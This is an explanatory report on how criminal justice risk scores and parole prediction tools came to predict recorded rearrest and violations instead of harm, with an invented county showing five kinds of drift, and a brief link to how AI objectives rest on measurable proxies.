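# How criminal justice risk scores came to predict rearrest, and what that suggests about AI objectives

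## What a risk score is and how its target is defined

Criminal courts, parole boards and prisons often base decisions about a person on what that person might do next. A risk score is a number used in these decisions that estimates the chance of a specified future event. It is calculated with a formula from facts about the person, such as age and past convictions. Parole officials in the United States had statistical forecasts of this kind in the 1920s. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues report in *Forks Over Knives* (2020) that more than 200 tools were in use worldwide by 2020.

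Risk scores are used at almost every stage of a criminal case. A judge setting bail may see an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. At sentencing, a probation officer's report to the judge may include a score. Prison staff use scores to assign security levels, parole boards use them when considering early release, and supervising officers use them to decide how closely to watch someone afterwards.

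Institutions justify using risk scores mainly as a way to protect people from harm, meaning injury or loss to victims. Yet most scores predict something the institution already records, such as a parole violation, a missed court date or a new arrest. Did the purpose the scores served in practice drift away from preventing harm over time, or did the scores never predict harm? And how much does the answer tell us about what to expect from AI systems, whose developers also base objectives on what they can measure?

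### How designers build one

Designers start with past cases whose outcomes are already on record. Greene and colleagues describe how Duwe developed MnSTARR, a tool for Minnesota's prisons, from the records of 11,375 men who left the state's prisons between 2003 and 2006. Duwe chose a new conviction within four years of release as the target outcome, which is the recorded event that the score would predict. Those four years are the follow-up period, so a man whose first new conviction came in the fifth year counts as a success.

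The next step is to choose the predictors, the facts that go into the formula. Duwe began with over 100 and used a statistical selection procedure to cut them to eight, including earlier failures under supervision, the total number of felony convictions, and convictions for giving the police false information. Each predictor has a weight, the amount by which it moves the score. In a statistical tool, the designers run a procedure on old cases to find the weights that give high scores to people who had the target outcome and low scores to those who did not. Every weight therefore depends on the choice of target, and predicting a different event from the same facts about the same men could produce quite a different formula.

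To turn an estimate such as 37% into a decision, designers also set cut-offs, the scores at which a person moves into a higher risk category. MnSTARR has four categories, and its cut-offs differ by sex and type of crime. Cut-offs also depend on how many people an agency can supervise closely. As a result, category labels can mislead. In *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 Iowa case, a tool with three categories rated the defendant "high-risk" for sexual reoffending, while another with five rated the same person "average risk".

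The last step is validation, which means checking the score against outcomes in cases that were not used to build it. This matters because, as Gottfredson and Gottfredson explain in *Accuracy of Prediction Models*, some of a formula's apparent accuracy comes from patterns that will recur in any similar group, and some comes from quirks of the group used to build it. The usual remedy is to build the score on half the cases and test it on the other half.

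They also warn about the base rate, the share of the whole group to whom the target outcome happens. Suppose 20% of parolees fail on parole. A tool that predicts parole outcomes with 78% accuracy would do worse than an official who assumed that nobody would fail, because the official would be right 80% of the time. An accuracy figure means very little until one knows how common the outcome is, and that depends on how the designers defined it.

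### Purpose, target outcome and proxy

A person's risk of reoffending can't be observed directly. For such cases, *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which is an unobservable abstraction such as socioeconomic status, and its measurement. Researchers operationalize a construct by choosing something observable and assuming that the two are linked. They often measure socioeconomic status by income, which mostly gives plausible results but understates the status of an artist with large savings and low earnings. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who build computer systems tend to forget that the link is an assumption and treat the measurement as the construct itself.

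COMPAS is a commercial criminal justice score that ranks defendants from one to ten. Its documentation defines recidivism, a return to crime, as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". The score's purpose is what the institution says it is for, such as protecting the public. The construct it is meant to measure is the person's tendency to commit further crimes, which no one records directly. Its target outcome is an arrest on file, which serves as a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for that tendency.

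A target outcome can fail to match a score's purpose because arrest differs from crime, or because crime differs from what the score is meant to address. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on the first problem, pointing out that the COMPAS definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. The second problem remains even when arrests are accurate. A shoplifting and a stabbing can each lead to an arrest within two years, and a yes-or-no target outcome treats them as the same event, though the harms are hardly comparable.

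Validation won't reveal either problem, because it compares the score with the proxy. Even if a score predicted arrests perfectly, we still wouldn't know how it relates to harm. Agreement between tools doesn't help much either. COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that rely on arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach think such agreement can be falsely reassuring, because the tools all share the same assumption. Gottfredson and Gottfredson had a related worry that researchers often check the reliability of their predictors but not that of the outcome. They compared this to measuring a table, where one should distrust a rubber yardstick but also check that the table doesn't stretch.

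### The steps from harm to record

Someone makes a decision at each of the several steps between an injury to a victim and an entry in a criminal record. To see what is lost and added along the way, suppose 1,000 people leave prison and an observer who misses nothing follows them for two years.

In that time 150 of them harm someone. Many more, 500 in all, commit an offence of some kind, because the law also forbids a good deal that injures nobody, such as possessing drugs or driving on a suspended licence. (The law also leaves some harmful conduct alone. The example ignores that.)

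The police learn of offences by 300 of the 500 people. Some victims don't report because they are afraid or expect nothing to come of it, and others never find out they are victims. Greene and colleagues list identity theft and tax fraud among the crimes notoriously hard to detect. The police usually learn of victimless offences only if officers go looking, so where they patrol affects whom they find.

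Officers arrest 240 of these 300 people, plus 20 others who did nothing. Real arrest records can also include arrests that never happened. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, a study for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Durose, Cooper and Snyder (2014) had to remove entries that recorded the issuing of a warrant as an arrest.

Prosecutors charge 200 of the 260 and courts convict 160. The offense on a conviction may not match what happened, since defendants who take plea bargains often admit to something less serious than the crime behind the arrest. Defendants who can pay for good lawyers may also escape conviction more often. Most crimes can drop out before this point. In the United Kingdom, only about 2% come before a court for sentencing, according to a figure that Greene and colleagues cite.

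Judges send 80 of the 160 back to prison. The authorities return another 70 for technical violations, which break the conditions of release but are not new crimes, such as failing a drug test or missing an appointment with a parole officer. In total, the prisons receive 150 people.

| Stage (invented figures) | People counted | Of these, people who harmed someone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 150 | 150 |
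| Offence | 500 | 150 |
| Offence known to police | 300 | 100 |
| Arrest | 260 | 80 |
| Charge | 200 | 70 |
| Conviction | 160 | 60 |
| Return to prison | 150 | 50 |

An agency that counted arrests would report a recidivism rate of 26%. Of the 260 people behind that figure, 180 harmed nobody, while 70 people who did harm someone go down as successes. Return to prison looks like a better proxy at first, since its rate of 15% is exactly the rate of harm. But only 50 people belong to both groups. A proxy can have the right rate and still pick out mostly the wrong people, and designers fit a score to individual people, so a matching rate is no reassurance. (How closely real arrests track real offending is an empirical matter, and the answer varies with the crime.)

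### One group, many recidivism rates

Recidivism has no generally accepted legal definition, but every official measure of it has three parts. Durose (2022), in *Recidivism of State Prisoners Released in 2008 and 2012*, lists them as a starting event, an outcome and a follow-up period. Someone has to choose each part, and might choose release from prison as the start, a new conviction as the outcome and three years as the period.

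Agencies choose how to measure recidivism largely by convenience. Das and Butts (2026) write in *Recidivism*, a report from John Jay College in New York, that agencies "monitor whatever data they can readily access": police forces track rearrests, probation offices track revocations (decisions to end someone's probation for breaking its terms) and prison administrators track readmissions. Practice differs even among agencies of the same kind. In a 2022 survey cited by Das and Butts, 32 of the 50 states reported actual returns to prison as a key measure, and 29 included revocations that could lead to prison. Some jurisdictions traditionally counted anyone who failed to report to a supervising officer for six months, while others counted these people only if their absence led to a return to prison.

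The definition of recidivism has a large effect on the measured rate. Durose and colleagues followed people who left state prisons in 2005 and calculated six different recidivism rates for them.

| Event that counts as recidivism | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 43.4% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Arrest that led to court proceedings | 26.3% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
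| Arrest that led to a conviction | 23.0% | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Arrest that led to a jail or prison sentence | 17.5% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| Arrest that led to a prison sentence | 10.0% | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| New prison sentence or return for a technical violation | 30.4% | 49.7% | 55.1% |

Between 10% and 77% of this cohort relapsed, depending on the definition. The rates fall steadily for events further into the criminal justice process, then rise again in the last row. They are not exactly comparable, because the arrest figures cover 30 states, the court figures 29 and the last row 23. In the first year, about three times as many people went back to prison as had an arrest that led to a new prison sentence. Most of that difference must come from technical violations, but these people may still have committed crimes. When police arrest a parolee for burglary, some local agencies record a burglary,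 some record a parole violation and some record both, and the researchers could not always tell from the file which practice an agency had followed.

The length of the follow-up period matters nearly as much as the event being predicted. Das and Butts cite a study of people who began federal probation in 2005. Just over a third were arrested again within eight years, and among them the median time to that arrest was 21 months. A two-year target like the one in COMPAS would have missed nearly half of the people rearrested within eight years. Greene and colleagues describe the same problem with violent crime. When researchers tested VRAG, a score for violent reoffending, over 3.5, 6 and 10 years, the base rate rose from 15% to 31% to 43%, and the tool's measured performance varied with it.

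A recidivism rate can also change when behaviour does not. Durose and colleagues compared people who left prison in 1994 and in 2005, adjusting for differences in age, offence and other traits. The share arrested again within three years rose from 66.9% to 71.6%, but the share arrested for a violent offence hardly changed, from 21.3% to 21.8%. Between the two dates, local police had begun reporting more minor offences to state record systems, and old paper files had been computerised. Durose and colleagues suspected that more complete records explained at least part of the rise, but they could not say how much, and they advised readers not to compare the published rates.

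Policy can also lower a rate. About 50% of people released from prison in 2005 had returned within three years, against 39% of those released in 2012, according to a brief from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation. Over the same years, at least two dozen states limited or banned reimprisonment for technical violations, which the council says may account for a large part of the fall. The share arrested again within five years fell much less, from 77% to 71%.

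Durose reports that 54% of people who left prison in 2012 were arrested within five years for a public order offence, a category that includes disorderly conduct, drunk driving and weapons violations. Only 28% were arrested for a violent offence, about the same share as in the 2005 group. The Bureau of Justice Statistics relaunched its public data tool in January 2026, but the tool still uses data on people who left prison in 2005, 2008 and 2012. *Introducing the Recidivism Patterns Explorer (RPE), the redesigned PRAT* (2026) lists three measures for these groups, which are a new arrest, a new conviction and a return to prison, and none for injury or loss to victims.

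## Five ways a scoring system can change what it serves

Today's measures alone don't show whether risk scores drifted away from harm. An agency that now counts arrests may once have counted something closer to injury, or it may always have counted arrests. To tell these histories apart, we need a definition of drift that excludes some histories.

A scoring system consists of a score, its cut-offs and the decisions that officials tie to them. The purpose it serves in practice depends on which events those decisions can prevent and what burdens they place on the people scored. Drift is a change in either of these between two dates, and it can happen in five ways. First, designers can replace the target outcome. Second, officials can put an old score to a new use. Third, they can move the cut-off or change the decision tied to it. Fourth, the surroundings can change while the score stays fixed.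 Fifth, the use of the score can alter the events it records, which this report calls feedback.

### One county, five changes

Alder County is an invented place where 1,000 people a year go home to wait for trial. The county builds a score from 0 to 10 that predicts missed court dates, and says the score's purpose is to get people to court. The 200 people who score 6 or more count as high risk and must report to a pretrial officer every week. Without the weekly reporting, 80 of them (40%) would miss a court date, as would 80 of the other 800 (10%). Each of the five changes is made separately to this original system.

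Suppose the designers replace the target and refit the formula to predict any new arrest before trial. The score keeps its name, scale and "high risk" label. The county still puts 200 people in that category, but 90 of them are different people. A 50-year-old who missed three traffic hearings drops from 7 to 3, while a 19-year-old with two earlier arrests and perfect court attendance rises from 3 to 7. Weekly reporting now reaches only 50 of the people who would miss court.

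A new use leaves the formula alone. Judges in Alder start looking at the pretrial score when they sentence people. Courts eventually convict 120 of the 200 high scorers, and judges who used to send 40 of them to jail now send 80. A score of 7 used to cost someone a weekly appointment and can now cost months in a cell, though nobody has tested whether it predicts anything that happens after a sentence. (Louisiana did something similar with TIGER, a prison score first meant for choosing rehabilitation programmes and later used to decide who could seek parole.)

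Or the county lowers the cut-off for supervision from 6 to 4. Nobody's score changes, and nothing in the validation study needs to change. But 400 people now report every week instead of 200, and only 20% of the newcomers would miss court. The county used to supervise 1.5 people who would have come to court anyway for every one who would have missed a date. Now it supervises 2.3. Keeping the cut-off at 6 but jailing high scorers instead of supervising them would be the same kind of drift.

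The surroundings change when the state starts texting every defendant a reminder the day before a hearing. Alder itself does nothing. Among its high scorers, the share who would miss court falls from 40% to 20%, the rate that used to go with a score of 4 or 5. The county once thought people at that level of risk were not worth supervising, but it now supervises 200 of them because they are still labeled "high risk".

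Feedback is the hardest to notice. Suppose weekly reporting reduces the number of high scorers who miss court from 80 to 50. Another 70 attend every hearing but miss an appointment with the officer, and the county's computer records both kinds of absence in a single field. The records therefore show 120 failures, or 60% of the group, so court attendance appears to have worsened when it has improved. If the designers later refit the score on these records, it will predict missed appointments as well as missed hearings, though its name will stay the same.

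| Alder County's system | People labelled high risk | Would miss court if left alone | Would attend anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Target replaced | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| New use at sentencing | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Cut-off lowered to 4 | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Text reminders | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Feedback, before any refit | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The rows for the new use and for feedback are identical to the original. In both cases, an auditor who checked only whether the score still identifies people likely to miss court would pass the county.

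### A gap that was there from the start

Now suppose Alder changes nothing, but has told voters from the start that the score protects them from violence. Of the 1,000 defendants, 30 injure someone before trial. Six of these are among the 200 high scorers and 24 are among the other 800. That is 3% of each group, so the label has never helped judges predict which defendants will injure someone.

In this sixth case, the gap between the system's target and its stated purpose was there from the start. It isn't drift, because the system was never closer to that purpose. A county whose score has drifted may be able to go back to an older version, but a county with an original gap must find a new target. Showing drift takes records from two dates, while showing an original gap takes the designers' target and the institution's stated purpose from the same date.

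Designers can build in such a gap without making an obvious mistake, by relying on an assumption they never test. Das and Butts describe the premise behind using recidivism as a default measure, that people who relapse more often and more quickly will probably keep doing so and cause more harm. If that premise is right, a score that predicts rearrest is a rough guide to harm, but if it is wrong, the gap was there at launch. A system that starts with a gap can also drift later, in either direction.

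### Drift, conversion and layering in political science

Political scientists use the word "drift" more narrowly. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) asked how American social programmes could survive most attempts to cut them and still protect people less and less. Work and family life had changed, and the programmes had not kept up. Hacker called this "drift", meaning a change in what a policy does without much change in its structure. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) reserve the term for rules that stay formally fixed, such as a minimum wage that loses value to inflation. In Alder, only the text reminders clearly meet that definition.

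Hacker's work adds that political inaction can be deliberate. A 1974 federal law exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to block amendments to keep the exemption. Similarly, if the budget of Alder's pretrial office depends on 200 people reporting every week, its managers have a reason to leave the old score unchanged.

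Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* defines three terms for the other changes. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, layering adds new rules on top of or alongside old ones, and conversion uses unchanged rules for new purposes. One of its examples of conversion is the YMCA, which went from a mainly religious mission to a broader community organisation. Alder's use of a pretrial score at sentencing is also conversion.

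The remaining fits are looser. Replacing a target resembles displacement, except that the parts an outsider can see (the name, the scale, perhaps the statute) stay the same. Lowering a cut-off is closest to layering, because Mahoney and Thelen include amendments to existing rules. But if the law leaves the cut-off to agency staff, moving it looks more like conversion. Streeck and Thelen, in their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), complained that scholars tended to understate institutional change or record it as minor adjustment, and a two-point change in a cut-off is easy to overlook in the same way.

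Feedback has no good counterpart on this list. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a short summary of Streeck and Thelen's scheme, includes another type, exhaustion, in which institutions contain the seeds of their own destruction. That type fits a score ruined by its own use, but not Alder's, which looks better on paper every year.

### Function creep and goal displacement

Writers on technology often describe new uses of old systems as function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops argues that creep differs from innovation partly because people fail to acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs discussion. Alder's new use at sentencing is therefore function creep if it slipped in through habit, but it probably wouldn't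 be if the county had debated the matter for a year.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this treats creep as an exception, when designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. A system that controls access to company grounds can also track attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz also asks who gets to decide what a system's purpose is. This question is less of a problem for a definition of drift that compares two dates, because one can describe what Alder's decisions did in each year without deciding what they should have been for. But it applies fully to the idea of an original gap, which assumes that the institution's stated purpose is its real one. An institution may state a purpose because it sounds good, and different officials may want different things from the same score.

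Goal displacement is an older idea and has little to do with displacement in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. Merton (1957) argued in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that bureaucracies need officials who follow rules reliably, and that the devotion this requires tends to turn rules from means into ends. His example is Bernt Balchen, who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The naturalisation bureau refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had travelled on a ship under the American flag.

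Merton's goal displacement helps explain why drift goes uncorrected. An officer in Alder who has come to think of the job as supervising everyone with a 6 won't ask what a 6 means now that everyone gets a text message. Goal displacement isn't a sixth route to drift, because Merton was describing officials' attitudes, which can shift while every score, cut-off and decision stays the same. The term also applies only to rules that once served their aim, so it can't describe a score that never did.

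### Concept drift in machine learning

Machine learning has a mathematical definition. Let *X* stand for the facts about a person and *y* for the outcome. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say that concept drift occurs when the joint probability of the two changes over time:

P<sub>t</sub>(X, y) ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>(X, y)

Because P(X, y) equals P(X) × P(y | X), the change can come from the mix of people, P(X), or from the chance of the outcome given the facts about a person, P(y | X). Text reminders change P(y | X), since they make a person with the same record less likely to miss court. If prosecutors stopped charging people for driving on a suspended licence, P(X) would change, but P(y | X) could stay the same. Researchers usually call a change in P(y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift, but usage varies. *One or Two Things We know about Concept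 Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use "drift" only for slow changes and call sudden ones "concept shift".

The definition assumes that the choice of *y* stays the same, but the designers of a scoring system can change it. When Alder replaces missed court dates with arrests, the designers are predicting a different *y* for the same defendants. The nearest technical term may be "criterion drift", which *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses for changes that come from an algorithm's own choices and not from the data. A new use or a lower cut-off need not change *X* or *y*.

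This matters because an agency might rely on software to warn it of drift. One of the best-known methods that Lu and colleagues describe raises an alarm when a model's error rate goes up significantly. If each "high risk" label in Alder is treated as a prediction of failure and every other label as a prediction of success, the original system is wrong about 200 people in 1,000. These are the 120 high scorers who would attend and the 80 others who wouldn't. Once missed appointments count as failures, the recorded errors fall to 160, so the alarm doesn't go off.

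*Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a form of feedback in which predictions trigger actions that influence the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the resulting data as D(θ), a distribution that depends on the model's parameters θ. The model therefore can't be validated once and for all against a fixed population. The usual response is to retrain it on newer data, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which the deployed model has already shaped that data.

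Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones, and Alder has both at once. Supervision brings 30 extra people to court and gives 70 others a new way to fail. They also separate learning from steering. A model can fit people better because it has found a real pattern, or because its use has pushed people towards what it predicted, and an accuracy figure alone won't say which. (Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, about measures that go bad once people act on them, cover some of the same ground.)

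### Announced changes, corrections and changes of wording

If the state legislature held hearings and voted openly to use Alder's score at sentencing, that would still be drift by the definition used here. People with a 7 would face the same extra months in jail with or without a vote, and the only validation study would still be about court dates. Legality doesn't settle the matter either. European data protection law forbids processing personal data in ways incompatible with the original purpose, but Kornweitz points out that what counts as incompatible is often unclear, and that agencies with broad security mandates can override the rule.

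It seems better to ask whether the system changed, and then separately whether anyone decided on the change openly. If only unannounced changes counted as drift, whether scores had drifted away from harm would depend partly on what officials chose to publicise. Still, a legislature that deliberately changes course hasn't drifted in the ordinary sense, and Koops's term preserves that distinction.

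A correction can undo earlier drift or be a new drift itself. If Alder gives missed appointments their own field in the computer, or refits the score so that "high risk" again means a 40% chance of missing court, it is undoing earlier drift. But if a county that promised protection from violence replaces missed court dates with recorded injuries, it has drifted towards its purpose, because it has moved to a target it never had before. We therefore can't tell whether a change was a bad idea just from knowing that it was drift.

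A change of wording is the case most likely to mislead a historian. Suppose Alder's officials, ten years later, began describing the score as a public safety tool but changed nothing else. The same 200 people would report to the same officers, so there would be no drift. But the new description would create a gap between purpose and target, and anyone who read only the later brochure would conclude that the gap had been there from the start. Historians therefore need to know the dates of statements of purpose as well as those of formulas.

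## Parole scores and the outcomes parole boards recorded

Parole boards were the first institutions to use risk scores, because the law gave them a great deal to decide. By 1925, 46 of the 48 American states had parole laws, and many had indeterminate sentences, under which a judge set a range and the board chose how much of it a person spent in prison. *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) describes a Minnesota man convicted of second-degree robbery, whom the board could release after about 19 months or keep for more than ten years. Minnesota's board published a list of things it would consider, such as prison conduct and character, but never said how much weight it gave each one.

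### Hart's proposal and the Illinois commission

In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, asked whether the information in parole files was useful. Warner compared 680 cases from the Massachusetts Reformatory on about 60 facts. The cases included 300 men who had succeeded on parole and 300 who had violated it. The differences looked small, and Warner concluded that the board was right to ignore nearly all of these facts.

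Hornell Hart, a child welfare researcher in Iowa, replied later that year that Warner had not tested whether the differences could be due to chance. None of the 300 successes reported a mother with an arrest or jail record, but 12 of the violators (4%) did. If a mother's record had nothing to do with violation, the chance that all 12 would be violators was less than 1 in 4,000. Hart proposed adding up many weak signals like this into a "prognostic score". The board could then see, for example, that 80% of past parolees with about 21 points had violated. He thought using the score could halve the violation rate.

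Hart proposed the score but didn't build it. The proposal already had a target outcome, taken from Warner's data, which classed each man as either a parole success or a parole violator.

Illinois was the first state to adopt such a score, after a scandal. In 1926 prisoners armed with scissors killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles for cash and political favours, according to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026). The governor appointed a commission of independent experts to propose reforms. Ernest Burgess, a University of Chicago sociologist on the commission, wrote a study of which prisoners succeed on parole.

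Burgess's 1928 study used the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. It covered 21 factors, including age, offence, nationality, intelligence and "social type", a label such as hobo, gangster or farm boy. At Joliet prison, where 28.4% of all the men violated parole, a man got a point for his work record if men with similar records had a lower violation rate than that. Men with a regular (12.2%) or irregular (24.3%) work record got a point, while men who had done only casual work (30.3%) or none (44.4%) did not. Burgess scored the other 20 factors the same way and added up the points, so every factor counted equally and a higher score meant a lower predicted risk of violation. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table.

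| Points | Men | Minor violation | Major violation | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 7.0% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 13.6% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 19.3% | 14.8% | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 15.0% | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 12.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

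### What counted as a violation

Vold noted that nearly 40% of the violations Burgess counted were minor or technical. In his own study of 1,192 men paroled in Minnesota between 1922 and 1927, Vold described what counted as a minor or major violation there. A minor violator might have married or bought a car without permission, or changed jobs without telling anyone. Persistent drunkenness, gambling or idleness also counted as minor if the parole agent reprimanded the man and gave him another chance. A major violator had committed a new offence, however small, or had run away. A man sent to prison for failing to support his child became a major violator if he had the money on parole and still didn't pay.

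Vold classed 56 of his 260 Minnesota violators as minor. If his definition was similar to the one used in Illinois, about a fifth of Minnesota violations involved no new offence and no flight, compared with nearly two-fifths in Illinois. A parole board that read "34% violate parole" next to a man's score could not tell from that figure what the violators had done.

The Joliet table does show that Burgess's score was related to more serious violations than broken rules. The rate of major violations rises at every step, from zero in the best group to 64% in the worst, while the rate of minor violations has no steady trend. This difference is partly because each man is counted in only one column, which left few men in the worst group to be counted as minor violators. Burgess had the data to build a score for major violations alone, but he awarded points according to the rate for all violations.

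Even a score for major violations could have been a poor guide to harm. In Minnesota, 39% of the men convicted of deserting their wives and children violated parole, compared with 10% of those convicted of sex offences. Under Burgess's rule, a man would get a point for a sex offence but not for desertion. These points are correct as a forecast of violations, but they do not reflect how much a new offence would harm a victim.

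### What the early authors argued about

Stevenson and Cox found that these early researchers liked to retell the history of their field as a series of improvements in technique, without "any conscious reflection about what risk assessment was trying to measure".

One of the best-known disputes was over how to weight the factors. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard who built a score at about the same time as Burgess, objected to counting every factor equally and gave more weight to the stronger ones. Vold scored the same Minnesota men both ways, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92.

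Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, questioned almost everything about the parole score except the outcome it predicted. He thought the files lacked the kind of knowledge that prisoners have of each other. He worked out a remedy with Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence at Joliet for a notorious murder. They asked several prisoners for hunches about how 150 others would do on parole, and drew up a list of warning signs that included too much interest in clothes. By 1950 other researchers could check 110 of the 150 cases. The hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and Schuessler reports that neither did much better than applying the overall rate to everyone.

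Still, Stevenson and Cox's claim is a little too strong, because Vold did ask what the outcome measured. In a 1915 study, Robert Gault collected official reports on 38,593 parolees in 18 states. The reports listed 17.4% as violators, and incomplete reports suggested that only about 5% of these had committed a felony, so Gault concluded that 80% of parolees became law-abiding citizens. Vold called this inference "preposterous", since officials could not keep track of men after discharge. He made two similar objections to Burgess's study, which counted men as successes if they broke the rules without getting caught or waited until their parole ended to return to crime. Some served several parole terms and were a "success" each time.

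Vold raised this problem but set it aside, arguing that a board still needs to know who will violate parole and that crimes after discharge are no more the fault of parole than of the rest of the penal system. This is the clearest reason any early author gave for predicting parole violations. Violations were the failures people would blame on the board, which mattered a good deal in Illinois after 1926, when the whole parole system was under attack. But they are not the same as the failures that hurt people most.

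The Gluecks tried another outcome. They and their staff traced 510 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory for five years after their parole had ended, and reported that 80% had not reformed, nearly the reverse of Gault's figure. Some of the difference comes from the longer follow-up and more thorough investigation, but some comes from how the Gluecks defined reform. As Stevenson and Cox point out, they counted behaviour they considered delinquent even when the authorities took no action, and in some cases even when it was not a crime. Their outcome no longer depended on the parole file, but it was closer to a judgement of character than a measure of harm.

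### Eugenic criminology

Stevenson and Cox's main thesis is that the idea of scoring came from eugenic criminology, the theory that people with inborn defects commit most crime. On this theory, a prison system should separate "normals", who can reform, from incorrigible types, and confine the incorrigible indefinitely, partly to stop them having children. Indeterminate sentences gave parole boards the power to do this, and a score offered a way to tell the types apart.

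Some of the evidence is that Hart's father had campaigned for prison colonies to bring about the "extinction of the defective delinquent", and that Burgess and Laune both belonged to the American Eugenics Society. The Gluecks argued openly for sterilisation and for lifelong confinement of women with the worst scores. The scores themselves are also evidence. Burgess's factors included mental age and nationality, and almost none described what a man had done since entering prison. A score like that can't measure whether someone has reformed, so Stevenson and Cox think it is more natural to read it as a ranking of fixed criminal propensity.

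They acknowledge the limits of this argument. Most early writing on scores did not say that the aim was to find born criminals. Burgess mainly studied the social causes of crime and wrote little about biology, and they concede that joining the society made him "simply a man of his time". They also deny that a tool's origins are enough to condemn its use today.

The thesis is at most a suggestive explanation for the choice of target. An author who believed that a violation revealed what type of person a man was would have little reason to care whether he had robbed a shop or married without permission, since either would be a symptom. That would explain why so few of them looked closely at the outcome. A simpler explanation also fits: violations were what the files contained. Vold criticised the outcome more sharply than anyone else in this group, even though, by Stevenson and Cox's account,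 he believed in innate character flaws.

### Fewer violations as better protection

Illinois began using the scores in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told the American Prison Association that parole had two objectives, protecting society and rehabilitating the criminal, and put protection "first, and foremost". Burgess reported that over 1,000 men paroled from one prison had violated parole at a rate 24.4% below what the tables predicted. At another prison, the rate was 40% below the prediction, or 18.8% below after correcting for the board's preference for good risks. Burgess concluded that the people of Illinois, "as measured by the decrease in violations", had been better protected than at any time in the past twelve years.

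Only that phrase connects the target to the purpose. But recorded violations would also fall if agents stopped reporting unauthorised car purchases. Burgess gave careful selection and better supervision much of the credit for the lower violations, but later tests make this less certain. Michael Hakeem checked a newer table against 1,108 men whom Illinois paroled in 1939 and 1940. They too violated less often than predicted, by about 13% on average, with declines at every level of the score. Schuessler thought that large social changes were responsible. If so, violations would have fallen whichever men the board released.

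### The federal Salient Factor Score

Illinois remained the only state with a parole score until the 1960s. The next important one was the federal Salient Factor Score. The United States Board of Parole, which decided on release from federal prisons, began using a new version of it in November 1973. To build that version, Hoffman and Beck (1974) report in *Parole Decision-Making*, they drew three samples from people released in 1970. They used the first (902 people) to construct the score and kept the other two (919 and 662) to validate it.

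They chose nine of 66 variables and combined them by Burgess's method of adding up points, except that two items could earn two points. More sophisticated methods fit the original sample better, but earlier research had found that this advantage disappeared on new cases. Examiners were also less likely to make mistakes with simple addition.

The table scores an invented prisoner, Frank Doyle, who is serving a sentence for bank robbery.

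| Item | What earns the points | Doyle | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | None = 2, one or two = 1 | Two | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations | None = 2, one or two = 1 | One | 1 |
| Age at first commitment | 18 or older = 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Present offence | No car theft = 1 | Bank robbery | 1 |
| Parole history | Never revoked = 1 | Never revoked | 1 |
| Drug history | No opiates or barbiturates = 1 | Used heroin | 0 |
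| Education | Finished 12th grade or equivalent = 1 | Left in 10th grade | 0 |
| Employment | Six months or more of the last two years = 1 | Eight months | 1 |
| Living plans | With spouse or children = 1 | With a brother | 0 |
| Total | Maximum 11 | | 6 |

In the two validation samples, 169 people scored 6, and 76.3% of them had a favourable outcome. Doyle's score of 6 puts him in the "good" category, which ran from 6 to 8. If he had stolen a car instead of robbing a bank, he would have scored 5 and dropped to "fair". The rate of favourable outcomes for a score of 5 was 70.7%. Car thieves did fail more often, so the item helps predict outcomes, even though most people would fear a bank robber more.

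The board accounted for seriousness separately, by combining the score with a six-level scale for the offence that had put the person in prison. A grid showed how long someone would usually serve for each combination of score and offence level. Doyle's robbery would count on the offence scale. The guidelines therefore covered how serious the last crime was and how likely the person was to fail on parole in any way, but not how serious the next crime might be.

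### The federal outcome and its footnote

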